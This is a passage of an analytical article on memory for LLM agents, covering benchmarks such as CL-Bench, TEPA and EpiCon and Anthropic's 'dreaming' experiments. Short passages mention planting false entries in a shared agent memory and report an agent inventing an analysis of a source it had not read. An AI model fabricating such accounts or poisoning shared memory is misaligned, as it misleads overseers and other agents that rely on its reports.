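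Most gains differ by a point or two between the two versions, but the gain for the notepad with GPT-5.4 is twice as large on the leaderboard as in the other version. Costs and the raw radio-monitoring scores are the same in both, so Asawa and colleagues probably changed the normalisation or the scores on other tasks.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. The evidence is good for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as full history with the same model and gained less than half as much. It is weak for Mem0, which matched full history with GPT-5.4 in the paper, scored higher on the leaderboard and cost the same. Claude Code is also within the margin of error of full history with Sonnet 4.6. It is safer to conclude that no memory system clearly beat full history and some did much worse. The margins of error are also too narrow, because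 they ran each agent without memory only once per task and did not account for the noise in that run.

Gains differ widely between tasks. Calculated from the raw scores, the top system's normalised gain is 71% on sales forecasting and 3% on poker. Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of its total gain, and the average over the other five tasks is about 16%. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain of any system on sales forecasting but the largest loss on poker, where it won 115 big blinds over 120 hands with its notes and 317 without them. Claude Code did best on the database task. Full history with the same model gained more than Claude Code on sales forecasting, although Asawa and colleagues write that no full-history system matched Claude Code on that task.

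A large gain can also come from a poor starting point. On the survival task, the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 gained more than any other system, but its estimates were worse than if it had reported each study's overall survival rate for every group of patients. The notepad therefore has a respectable gain in the table but a reward of only 3.5%.

The learning curves for the top system show no sign of compounding. Its sales forecasts improve by the third round and then hold steady. In radio monitoring, its advantage grows as it encounters more channels. On bug fixing, poker and survival, the curves with and without experience mostly overlap. But CL-Bench is not well suited to detecting compounding, since each task has a limited number of facts to discover. The models tested are also no longer the newest, and Anthropic has since run newer Claude models on the database task.

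### How the agents failed to learn

A common failure was overreacting to the latest result. In a sales run, the agent received a score of 0.945 for its forecasts and decided that it had predicted too many sales of some furniture in New York, including a king-size bed frame. It changed the bed frame forecast to about 228 a year for the next five years. The next score was 0.936, and the agent decided that it had predicted too few. Its new forecast started at 321 and rose by about 16% a year to 580. By then the agent had several years of sales data, enough to estimate a long-run growth rate, but it gave more weight to one year's error.

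The opposite failure appeared on the database task, where agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback that their answers were wrong. A full history doesn't protect against this, because it contains the correction alongside every earlier query and answer based on the mistake.

In other cases the agent had the right information and didn't use it. The fifteenth survival study covered 148 patients and lacked the variables that define 28 of the 36 groups. Earlier studies had recorded those variables, including family history and years of education, so the agent could have used them to estimate survival for the missing groups. Instead it concluded that the groups came "from a different study schema" and submitted the study's overall survival rates for all 28. It scored 0.005 out of a maximum of about 0.16. ACE had a similar problem in radio monitoring, where the agent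 mostly needs to keep a list of frequencies. Over 90 scans, it scored a total of 19.78 with the playbook and 19.76 without it, while the same model with full history scored 46.2. A playbook may work better for general advice than for a growing list of exact values.

Asawa and colleagues also split each system's gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change, when the agent has only older experience to use, and plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest stability, while full history and Claude Code adapted fastest within a stage. ACE and full history with GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability. These figures are based on few observations, and in the database task only question 21 tests what an agent carries across the migration.

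### Histories too long to keep

Keeping the full history works on CL-Bench because even the longest task has only 120 problems, so most or all of the record fits in the context window. If each database question adds 2,000 tokens, the history reaches 80,000 tokens after 40 questions, which current models can read. After 4,000 questions it would reach 8 million, which exceeds a one-million-token window. Cost becomes a problem sooner because the harness resends the history with each question, so ten times as many questions means about 100 times as much text to process. Discounts for repeated text lower the price but don't change how fast it grows.

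CL-Bench therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that condensing the history while it still fits in the context window tends to lose useful information or add false generalisations. Once the history no longer fits, the harness has to leave something out, and the only choice is how to select what stays. Claude Code nearly tied with full history, which suggests that condensing need not hurt performance much, but on tasks this short it may not have had to condense very often. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments can run much longer, and Asawa described plans for longer tasks in a 2026 talk on the benchmark, *Beyond Static Intelligence*.

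Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, argue that an external memory doesn't remove the trade-off between learning new things and retaining earlier ones, because old and new experiences compete for retrieval into a limited context. One remedy is to store skills by type of task and retrieve them only for tasks of the same type, as Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) did in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*. On a 12-round test of code repair, this raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816 with the same stored skills. Over 27 further task sequences, the separated memory beat a common one by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055. The common memory was therefore slightly worse than never updating, even though the system tested each skill before storing it.

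*MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests memory on the real histories of software projects, shows a similar pattern. It finds that memory can help an agent locate and edit the right lines, but that memory makes the result worse more often when the histories are noisier. Full trajectories kept useful information about how earlier developers or agents had worked. The experiments used only one agent with one model.

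*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a larger test, with 120 professional tasks of five levels each. Agents keep their notes and skills from task to task, and they must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels. That figure reflects ability as well as learning, and the main comparison, between agents with one and two chances to submit their work, doesn't separate the two. A second chance raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 points, but this mostly measures how well agents use feedback on their current work. Measuring how much the notes from earlier tasks helped would require the same agents to repeat the tasks without those notes, as in CL-Bench.

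### Streams built for reuse

All 12 CL-Bench entries are single systems that learn from their own past, so the benchmark tests accumulation over time but not whether agents can share what they learn. A simple extension would have one agent answer the first ten database questions and give its notes to a second agent for the next ten, then compare the second agent's score with that of an agent using its own notes.

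*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) also studies single agents, but controls how the tasks relate to one another. In CL-Bench, the problems share an environment. In AgentCL's "compositional" streams, the solution to an early task, or the evidence gathered for it, is designed to be reusable in a later one, much as finding a place was part of finding its zip code in AWM's map example. The paper compares these with "naive" streams, where earlier work is not guaranteed to be useful. The tasks cover coding, online research and language reasoning.

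The compositional streams separated good memory designs from poor ones much more clearly than the naive streams did. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped only slightly and sometimes made agents worse. A gain on a compositional stream is therefore best read as how much memory can help when there is something to reuse. The gain in ordinary work depends on how often tasks overlap, and the results on naive streams suggest that tasks not designed to overlap may do so only a little.

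## Shared notes revised between sessions: Anthropic's memory experiments

Neither CL-Bench nor AgentCL tests what happens when several agents read and write the same notes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells a memory system designed for this. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory*, published on 6 November 2026, reports experiments on how such notes should be written, corrected and organised. The company is testing its own product with its own models, so the results need more caution than those of outside researchers, although one experiment reuses CL-Bench's database task.

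### A folder that several agents can open

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, starts every session with an empty context. To carry information between sessions, a developer attaches a memory store, a collection of text files. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the store appears to the agent as an ordinary folder, and the agent reads and edits it with the same tools it uses for other files. The harness adds a short description of each store to the agent's instructions so that the agent can find it.

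A session can have up to eight stores, and many agents can use the same one. Each store is attached as read-only or writable. A company might keep its coding standards in a read-only store that all its agents share and give every project its own writable store. This resembles the hybrid layout Huang and colleagues describe. The file system enforces the permissions, so an agent can't edit a read-only store even if it decides the standards are wrong.

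Every change to a file saves a new version, marked with the session that made it, and the service keeps these versions for at least 30 days. To undo a change, a developer has to find an earlier version and write its text back, because no single command does this. A store holds up to 10,000 files. Once it is full, agents can still edit existing files but can't create new ones, so somebody has to delete or merge old notes before then.

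### Dreaming, and the path of one note

An agent that writes a note during a task has to guess what will matter later, often before it knows whether its current plan will work. Anthropic addresses this with a second pass over the notes between sessions, which it calls dreaming. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, a dreaming job reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and builds a new store from what remains, leaving the original unchanged. Developers choose how often to run the job and whether to review its changes before agents use them, as Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents* describes.

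PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum, describes the four layers in which Anthropic stores experience.

| Layer | What it holds | How the next session uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Session log | The full record of requests, actions and observations | To check what actually happened |
| Notes | Observations, rules and plans that the agent judged important | To reuse earlier experience |
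| Wiki | Pages on particular topics, with links between them | To follow connections between facts |
| Text supplied at the start | A few lines that most sessions need | To have them without searching |

Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian report on the experiments, describes in full a mistake in the video game Pokémon Red that shows how a note moves through these layers. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A Pokémon Center, where the player heals its team, is outside the entrance. The log recorded Claude's passage through the area, but Claude wrote a note that put the building on the eastern side of the mountain, so each time it left the building, it believed it had already crossed the cave. It fell off the same one-way ledge three times, walked back to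 the previous city and never reached Cerulean City on the far side.

The researchers then ran dreaming on the same folder of notes. The model compared the notes with the word-for-word log and found and corrected the mistake. With the revised folder, Claude went straight back to the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

In a store with all four layers, the corrected note would next go onto a wiki page about Mt. Moon, with links to pages on the ledge and Cerulean City. The text supplied at the start of the next session might then include the line "You are west of Mt. Moon and need to go through the cave". Each layer is shorter than the one below it and omits more of the evidence. The correction was possible only because the harness had kept the log. With only the note, a later review could not have discovered that the building was on the other side.

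Both runs began with the same notes, which makes this a fairly clean test of dreaming. But there was only one run of each kind, and dreaming may have changed other notes in the folder. A stricter test would correct only the line about the Pokémon Center and repeat both runs several times.

Choosing the text for the start of a session is difficult because the harness must select it before the agent's needs are clear. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from another benchmark, Continual-ARC, in which puzzles recur after a delay. One agent framework had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it selected only six memory entries before receiving each task. Those entries included the right rule in 40 of the 154 cases where it was available (26%).

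Old logs may also add little when the work itself leaves good records. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026) reports that a software company that had built a product around session logs found no benefit on programming tasks from letting agents search them, provided the agents had other sources of context. Automatic review of the logs didn't help much either unless a person took part. This is probably because a code repository already preserves most of what earlier sessions achieved. Pokémon Red doesn't record the routes a player has tried without success, so an agent has more to gain from writing them down.

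### The database task with and without notes

For the CL-Bench database task, Anthropic started a new session for each question, and only a folder of notes carried over. After each answer, the agent received the correct solution and could update the folder before the next session. Agents without memory answered the same questions from scratch. PyTorchKR gives the average scores below, and the last column applies CL-Bench's formula for normalised gain.

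| Model | Without memory | With memory | Difference | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 | about 60% |

These are large gains. Each query lowers the score by a fifteenth of a point, so if every answer is right, a score of 0.655 corresponds to 5.2 queries per question and a score of 0.838 to 2.4. With one query per question the score would be 0.933, so it could rise by only about another tenth of a point.

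Opus 5, the weakest of the three models, benefited most from the notes. It trailed Opus 5.5 by 0.09 without them and by at most 0.02 with them. The notes plausibly supplied facts about the database that the newer model was better at working out during a session. AWM's gains also shrank when Ouyang and colleagues reran it on newer models.

Changing the model can matter more than adding a memory. In CL-Bench's own results, Claude Code with the older Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.205 without experience and 0.551 with it. Opus 5.5 scored 0.655 without notes. The harnesses differ, so this isn't a strict comparison, but it shows why it would be misleading to compare an old model and memory system with a new model and memory system and credit the memory with the difference.

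Stronger models may also write better notes. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports that after a failure, they reflected on it unprompted, checked their explanation and only then recorded a rule. Unchecked guesses and outdated entries interfered with later tasks. The scores in the table can't show how much this process contributed, because each model used its own notes. Researchers could find out by swapping notes between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

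### Ten files and four badges

The same problem affects the best-known result in Anthropic's article. Two models played Pokémon Red for about 10,000 steps, each with a folder where it could write anything. Badges, which a player wins by defeating gym leaders, measure progress.

| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Characters of notes | nearly 1 million | about 43,000 |
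| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often opened a new file for a single battle, object or character. Many of these notes went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more time tidying them. Qubit reports that the model once created and deleted files for 17 steps in a row without making a move. Fable 5 mainly recorded plans it had tried and rules it had worked out. It didn't write down how much money it had or its position on the map, which it could read off the screen at any time.

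The volume of notes also affects how an agent can use them. At about four characters per token, Fable 5's folder came to roughly 11,000 tokens, which an agent can reread in full at the start of every session. Sonnet 3.7's folder came to nearly 250,000 tokens, so the model would have had to choose which of its 413 files to open and could easily have missed the one it needed.

Something other than writing less may explain Fable 5's three extra badges. Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025 and Fable 5 from June 2026, and a newer model is likely to read the screen and plan its moves better whatever it writes down. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, also points out that Anthropic describes one game per model, which is not a statistical comparison. Unlike the database task, the Pokémon comparison has no run without notes, so Fable 5 might have won four badges even with an empty folder.

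Some of the difference between old and new models may come from missing guidance. According to PyTorchKR, how much memory helped in Anthropic's experiments depended on the instructions as well as the model. Instructions are part of the harness, so developers can change them. If developers can get an older model to record tested rules and leave out whatever is on the screen by telling it to, they can have some of the newer model's habits without paying for the newer model.

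### A wiki from 350,000 documents

Dreaming can also turn existing documents into a new resource, such as a wiki. Anthropic bought the software company Stainless in May 2026, and the researchers used about 350,000 of Stainless's internal documents, totaling some 420 million tokens. Claude turned them into a wiki over 128 dreaming sessions. The test had 25 questions about the documents, scored by the share of grading criteria that the answers met.

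An agent scored 13% with a wiki from two sessions and 48% with a wiki from 128 sessions. An agent that only searched the original documents scored higher, at 53% according to PyTorchKR and 54% according to IT之家. Both report 61% for the wiki and search together, so the 128-session wiki was slightly worse than search alone but added 7 or 8 points when combined with it. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) presents the rise from 13% to 48% as the benefit of having the wiki, but the agent already had a barely started wiki when it scored 13%.

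On 25 questions, an 8-point advantage equals two more questions answered in full, and it could easily disappear with another set of questions. The rise from 13% to 48% equals almost nine questions and is much less likely to be due to chance.

Going from 2 sessions to 128 means doubling the number six times, so the score rose by an average of 35/6, or 5.8 points per doubling. If every doubling added the same amount, the score after n sessions would be

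score(n) = 13 + 5.8 × log₂(n/2)

On this curve, gains accumulate but do not compound, because each session adds fewer points than the one before. The first doubling takes two extra sessions, which add an average of 2.9 points each. The last takes 64 extra sessions, which add an average of 0.09 points each. Another 5.8 points would require 128 more sessions.

Other curves would also fit the first and last scores. With a constant gain of 0.28 points per session, the score after 64 sessions would be about 30%, whereas the formula above gives 42%. If the gains compounded, it would be below 30%.

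Even then, the improvement might reflect how much Claude had read rather than how well it reviewed its notes. Divided over 128 sessions, 420 million tokens come to 3.3 million per session, more than a model with a one-million-token window can read at once. Two sessions could have covered only a small part of the archive in any detail. A wiki that covers more documents helps answer more questions, even if later sessions never improve an existing page. To measure the value of review alone, researchers would have to let Claude read the whole archive once and then vary only the number of sessions it spends revising its notes.

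The wiki did better than direct search on questions that required connecting several sources. Portfolio reports that in an experiment with documents on mergers and acquisitions, Claude answered 87% of such questions correctly with its wiki and 73% by searching the documents directly. PyTorchKR reports that the wiki brought no clear benefit on another of Anthropic's tasks, where finding a single document was usually enough. This makes sense because a wiki page can gather facts in advance that an agent would otherwise have to find in separate searches.

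Building the wiki and keeping it up to date both take a lot of computation. Reading all the Stainless documents once takes 420 million tokens, or 16.8 million for each of the 25 test questions. If the wiki then saved 100,000 tokens of searching per question, it would take 4,200 questions to save as many tokens as that reading used. A company whose agents consult the same archive every day might reach that number quickly, but a small team with occasional questions would do better to search.

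### When several agents write at once

When several agents share a store and edit the same file at the same time, one agent's changes can erase another's. A single agent with its own notes doesn't have this problem.

Programmers call it a lost update when two agents start from the same copy of a file, each saves a complete new version, and the second save overwrites the first. If both agents were adding facts to a table of contracts, the additions from the agent that saved first would be lost.

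| Step | What happens | Facts in the saved table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A reads the table | 10 |
| 2 | Agent B reads the table | 10 |
| 3 | A adds a renewal date and saves | 11 |
| 4 | B adds a late fee to its own copy and saves | 11 |

The table should now hold twelve facts. B's copy dates from before A's change, so saving it removes the renewal date. Neither agent has made a mistake it could notice, and neither gets an error message. A language model can easily spend a minute or more between reading a file and saving it, which leaves time for another agent to change it.

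Giving each contract its own page avoids most of these losses, because agents working on different contracts then never save the same file. Two agents working on the same contract could still erase each other's work.

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that several agents can use the same store "without overwriting each other". The two agents in the contract example would overwrite each other, since each saves a full copy of the same file. The company's documentation describes an optional safeguard. An update can include a fingerprint of the text it was based on, and the service then refuses the update if the file has since changed. The agent has to read the file again and repeat its edit. But the documentation describes this check for updates that a developer's program sends to the service, whereas agents normally write with their file tools.

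The safeguard also creates a lot of extra work when many agents share one page. If ten agents read the same version and all try to save, one succeeds and nine have to start again. In the worst case, only one agent succeeds in each round, so ten changes take 10 + 9 + ... + 1 = 55 attempts, and n agents need n(n + 1)/2. Each attempt may involve rereading and rewriting the whole page, so separate pages usually take less work.

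However, separate pages make some questions harder to answer. To find out which contracts expire next year, an agent has to open every page or consult an overview, and an overview that all the agents edit would bring back the original problem. A single dreaming job can write the overview after the agents have finished. It writes to a new store, so it can't overwrite anything in the old one. But if agents keep adding notes to the old store while the job runs, those notes may be missing from the new one. Developers therefore need to either stop the agents from writing until the switch to the new store, or copy the late notes across.

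## Errors and outdated facts in shared memory

When one agent's save erased a renewal date from the contract table, it left a gap in the store. A wrong entry can do more harm than a gap, because agents read it and act on it. A note that was correct when an agent wrote it can become outdated. An agent may also record a guess as if it had checked it, as Claude did when it put the Pokémon Center on the wrong side of Mt. Moon. A flawed attempt may be stored as an example to follow. Even a correct entry can mislead an agent that retrieves it for the wrong task.

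### When the facts change

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether outdated notes can leave an agent worse off than having no notes. The agent chooses a tool for each task, and its memory records which tool worked for that type of task. Each run has four phases of 40 tasks. The notes stay correct in the first phase and mostly correct in the second. In the third, the full reversal, the benchmark starts accepting a different tool, and the agent receives no notice of the change. The fourth returns to the earlier conditions. Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment 50 times with different random tasks. The table gives the share of tasks solved during the reversal.

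| Type of memory | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
| Append-only: keeps every note in use | 0.210 |
| Last-write-wins: replaces a note with a newer one on the same subject | 0.210 |
| Temporal recency: prefers recent notes | about 0.21 |
| Reactive forgetting: clears the memory after failures | 0.796 |
| Oracle reset: clears the memory exactly when the phase changes | 0.812 |
| TEPA: withdraws the notes that new evidence contradicts | 0.950 |

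Last-write-wins did no better than append-only because it saved a note only after a success. The agent followed the old note, failed, saved nothing, and followed the old note again. An agent without notes sometimes picked the right tool.

Zhou and colleagues' method, TEPA, counts how often later evidence supports a note (s) and contradicts it (f). It estimates the note's reliability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) and withdraws the note if this falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A note that had worked ten times would need 25 failures to be withdrawn under this rule, so a second rule withdraws a note when its recent success rate drops below 0.34. Two failures in three tries can be enough. Withdrawn notes go to an archive that agents don't normally search. With this step switched off, TEPA scored 0.211.

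TEPA beat the oracle reset, which is odd because Zhou and colleagues call the reset an upper bound. They attribute this to the weak program that acts after a reset. A reset also discards notes that are still correct, which may explain part of the difference. TEPA's caution also lowered its score slightly outside the reversal phase. Its lead over append-only memory across all 160 tasks was 0.167, less than the 0.185 that the reversal phase alone contributes, so append-only memory was about two points better on average in the other three phases.

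Zhou and colleagues also give a condition under which memory does net harm:

ξ × η > b

Here ξ is the share of tasks in which an outdated note appears, η is the probability that the agent follows it, and b is the benefit from notes that are still correct. An agent that sees an outdated note in 20% of tasks and follows it half the time loses 10 percentage points, so the memory is worth having only if its correct notes add more than that.

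The agent in the reversal experiment was a scripted program that followed its notes. A language model might notice repeated failures and try something else, so 0.210 is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. But language models also often follow outdated notes. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the small model Qwen-3.5-9B chose the outdated value in 61% to 66% of cases, whether it had the full history, a keyword search or a dedicated memory system.

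When a language model answered questions from a stream of stated facts, TEPA scored 0.890 and append-only memory scored 0.583. Last-write-wins also scored 0.890, so overwriting the old fact is enough when the new one is stated plainly. On questions that require combining several facts, TEPA scored 0.040 and append-only memory scored 0.080. On a test with changing user preferences, a stricter version of TEPA only matched having no memory.

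### Guesses saved as facts

Models also add facts to a store that were not in their source material. In *StaleBench* (2026), GLM-4.6 wrote notes from a stream of dated facts, and about a quarter of the top-ranked notes mentioned years later than 2020, which the stream did not cover. For the cyclist Sagan, it added a team that he did join later but that the stream never mentioned. A second model answered 61.3% of questions correctly from these notes, compared with 83.3% from notes written by a smaller model. The test accepts only the answer that the stream supports, so some of these errors might be harmless elsewhere. In a company's records, however, a model could easily replace a local exception with its general knowledge.

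Once a guess is in shared memory, it looks like any other entry. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, describes an experiment in which an agent's memory kept an outdated conclusion but not its source. The agent could no longer correct the conclusion, which was worse than having an empty memory. The solution was to save the source first.

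### Copying earlier attempts

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that retrieve similar past attempts and use them as examples. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the recorded output, which the paper calls experience-following. Experience-following spreads good solutions, but an agent that copies a mistake may save the result, and the mistake may be copied again in a later task.

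They compared four rules for what enters the store. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What enters the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

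The hospital agent did worse with 2,411 records than with its first 100. To find out how much of the harm came from errors, Xiong and colleagues compared the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same examples, but with correct paths in place of the agent's own. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored every attempt, and also when a language model chose which attempts to store. It closed when the agent stored only attempts close to the known answer. Errors could compound if the agent copies bad records and stores the results, but the gap would also widen if errors accumulated at a steady rate.

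Deleting records helped only when the judge of the agent's results was reliable. One rule removed records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results. Many of these resembled the new task but gave the agent little to follow. When the known answers were used to judge results, this rule raised the three scores to 42.7%, 51.8% and 67.7%. When a language model was the judge, the network agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. A simpler rule, which removed rarely retrieved records, shrank the strictly selected stores by 60% to 83% and lowered scores by at most 1.5 points.

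The bottom row of the table is a best case, because few agents outside a benchmark can check their work against a known answer. An accurate judge is probably more important when agents store examples than when they store advice. This may explain why the judge had a large effect on these agents, which imitate whole attempts, while a more accurate judge made little difference in ReasoningBank, which stores short lessons. The content of such lessons mattered little in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

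### One wrong entry and fifty agents

Suppose a wrong entry turns up in 5% of tasks. One agent that does 20 tasks meets it about once (0.05 × 20). If 50 agents share the store and each does 20 tasks, they meet it about 50 times. The same arithmetic applies to a correct entry, which helps about 50 times instead of once. For the store as a whole,

net effect = retrievals × [(1 − w) × benefit − w × harm]

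where w is the share of retrieved entries that are wrong. Sharing increases the number of retrievals and leaves the bracket unchanged, so it makes a good store more valuable and a bad one more harmful. If a correct entry saves two minutes and a wrong one costs 18, the store does net harm once more than 10% of the retrieved entries are wrong.

The damage from a shared error depends on how quickly somebody corrects it. If nobody notices until all 1,000 tasks are done, the agents will have encountered it 50 times. If they report failures and the store withdraws an entry after three, the group loses about three tasks, plus any already under way. If 50 agents had private copies of the same error and each had to discover it alone, they would lose about three tasks each, or 150 in total.

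Agents that read a wrong entry sometimes write new entries based on it. If this happens one time in ten, 50 readings add five more wrong entries, and deleting the original doesn't remove them. A second agent that checks the work may miss the mistake because it has read the same entry. Anyone who can write to a shared store can also plant a false entry, which may influence other agents long after the session in which it was written.

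### Remedies and their costs

If every entry includes the session or document it came from, an agent can check the entry and decide how far to trust it. The newest statement isn't always right. *LEDGER* (2026) notes that an outdated document or the agent's own earlier mistake may contradict a stored fact.

Recording sources also makes it easier to find conclusions that depend on a fact that has changed. *PACMI* (2026) adapts an old idea from AI, in which a program records the premises behind each conclusion and withdraws the conclusion when a premise fails. Few memory systems seem able to do this. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark in which systems scored 3% on carrying a change through to dependent entries. Tracking premises adds work at every save, and if a model lists the premises, it may leave some out.

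Expiry dates take little effort to implement and suit facts with a known lifetime, such as who is on call this week. They are less useful for facts that change without warning. Preferring recent notes didn't help in Zhou and colleagues' reversal phase, and on their stream of stated facts it scored 0.510, below the 0.583 for keeping everything. A short expiry period also removes correct notes, so agents have to rediscover the facts in them.

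*MoM* (2026) argues that old versions of entries should stay on record but out of active use, because a memory that overwrites entries can't recover from a mistaken change. Edits can also damage unrelated entries. In another StaleBench test, a model reviewed the five entries nearest to each new statement and could keep, rewrite or delete them. Only 1.3% of the answers were then outdated, but later searches found no version of 13.3% of the facts.

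Storing old versions takes few resources, but someone still has to notice the error and undo its effects. Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 66 deal with forgetting and 27 with rollback (returning to an earlier state). None reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or how many resources it takes. The survey doesn't cover the whole field, but its searches targeted work on oversight and rollback, so the shortage is probably real.

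Review can stop an error before it enters the store. The stricter version of TEPA adds three task runs per note to test it on three tasks: one where it should help, one where it might do harm, and one unrelated to it. Human review is even slower. If 50 agents each do 20 tasks and propose one note per task, a reviewer who spends a minute on each note needs almost 17 hours.

### Admission as artificial selection

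*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) compares choosing which notes enter a shared store to artificial selection, in which breeders choose which plants or animals reproduce. Agents write candidate notes, a person or an automated process selects among them, and the selected notes influence what later agents do. Every store has a selection rule, even if the rule is to keep everything.

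| What decides | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every note stays | Saving notes with little effort | False notes persist |
| Tests or scores | Qualities that a test can measure | Notes that raise the score without being good |
| Automated checks against principles that people wrote | Large numbers of notes | Gaps in the principles |
| A person or committee | Judgment, and keeping agents' roles distinct | Delay and bias |

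One proposal is to strictly review only the notes that are meant to affect several agents. Notes that define one agent's role stay private, so that agents with different roles, such as a formal critic and an archive searcher, don't turn into the same generalist. Rejected and replaced notes stay on record so that later agents can see what failed.

Cuadros and colleagues' evidence for the proposal comes from the records of one group of agents, not from a controlled experiment. The records cover 12 logged events and eight principles that the group's operator approved. Before the review process existed, three false entries remained in an automatic memory file until an audit. After the process began, an agent still invented an analysis of a source it hadn't read, which led to a new rule that agents should abstain in such cases. Cuadros and colleagues acknowledge that these records can't show whether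 human approval works better than the alternatives.

Xiong and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the missing comparison. It tested storing every attempt (no selection), storing those a language-model judge approved (automated selection), and storing those that passed a check against known answers (an ideal human reviewer). The results favor strict selection, but the experiment used single agents, and its stand-in for a human reviewer was never wrong and never fell behind.

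### Tencent's Team Memory

In August 2026, the Chinese technology company Tencent released a test version of Team Memory, a shared store for agents and their users. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) says the store holds chat memory, skills, wiki pages made from documents, and an index of a team's code. New items are private by default, but owners can share them with one agent, selected users or agents, or the whole team. Items have versions, and skills go through review before they are shared. Tencent's own announcement, *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (AAP), gives the example of a troubleshooting skill that one developer creates and the team reviews before other agents use it.

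These controls govern who can read an item and which version is current. Kerner found no process in Tencent's documentation for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents have already used, or for resolving conflicts between two agents' memories. Benchmarks have only begun to cover shared stores. *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a memory shared by several users handles updates, enforces access rights and forgets information when it should.

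Suppose an agent writes a note that a payment program retries failed charges up to three times, and the team later reduces the limit to one. Correcting the note helps every agent that reads it from then on, but it doesn't fix the code and two further notes that another agent has already based on the old version. To find that work, the team would need a record of which agents retrieved the old version and what they produced afterwards.

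## Passing experience between different agent systems: EpiCon

Team members who share a store may use different agents. One may run OpenAI's Codex and another an open model in a different harness. In most of the experiments described so far, an agent read its own notes, so the results don't show whether those notes would help a different agent. A lesson may concern a mistake that only one model makes or a tool that only one harness has.

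*EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tests whether experience carries over to an agent with a different harness or backbone. EpiCon, short for Episodic Consolidation, is a memory system for tasks that involve images, such as reading a scanned document, reproducing a chart in code or finding a route on a transit map. It stores lessons in a bank that doesn't belong to any one agent.

### How a lesson gets into the bank

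Two small models, with 2 billion weights each, manage the memory. The first, the memory controller, works on one question at a time. Suppose an agent plans a metro journey and fails because it mistakes a point where two lines cross for a station. The controller reads the question, the images, the answer, the trajectory and its previous note. It writes a new note with advice ("look for a station symbol before changing lines") and the coordinates of the part of the map that supports it. The software cuts out that part and can show it with the advice on the next attempt. If the agent fails again, the controller can rewrite the advice, choose another part of the map or drop the image. It also decides each time whether the agent needs to see the stored image. In most tests, showing the image selectively gave better scores than always showing it, and it took less time.

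The second model, the tree self-organizer, stores the lessons from many questions in a tree, with individual lessons as leaves and summaries of related lessons in the branches. It can merge overlapping groups, split groups that have become too broad, and summarize what several lessons have in common. A summary with enough support can become a general rule. For a new question, a text search finds candidates in the tree, and the organizer picks rules, a single lesson, or nothing.

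How the lessons are organized can determine whether they help or hurt. On ParseBench, a test of converting documents into structured text, Codex scored 57.1 without memory, 52.2 with a plain list of lessons, and 67.3 with a tree of lessons from the same source questions. On MATH-Vision, a set of math problems with diagrams, the list did almost as well as the tree (43.6 against 45.2).

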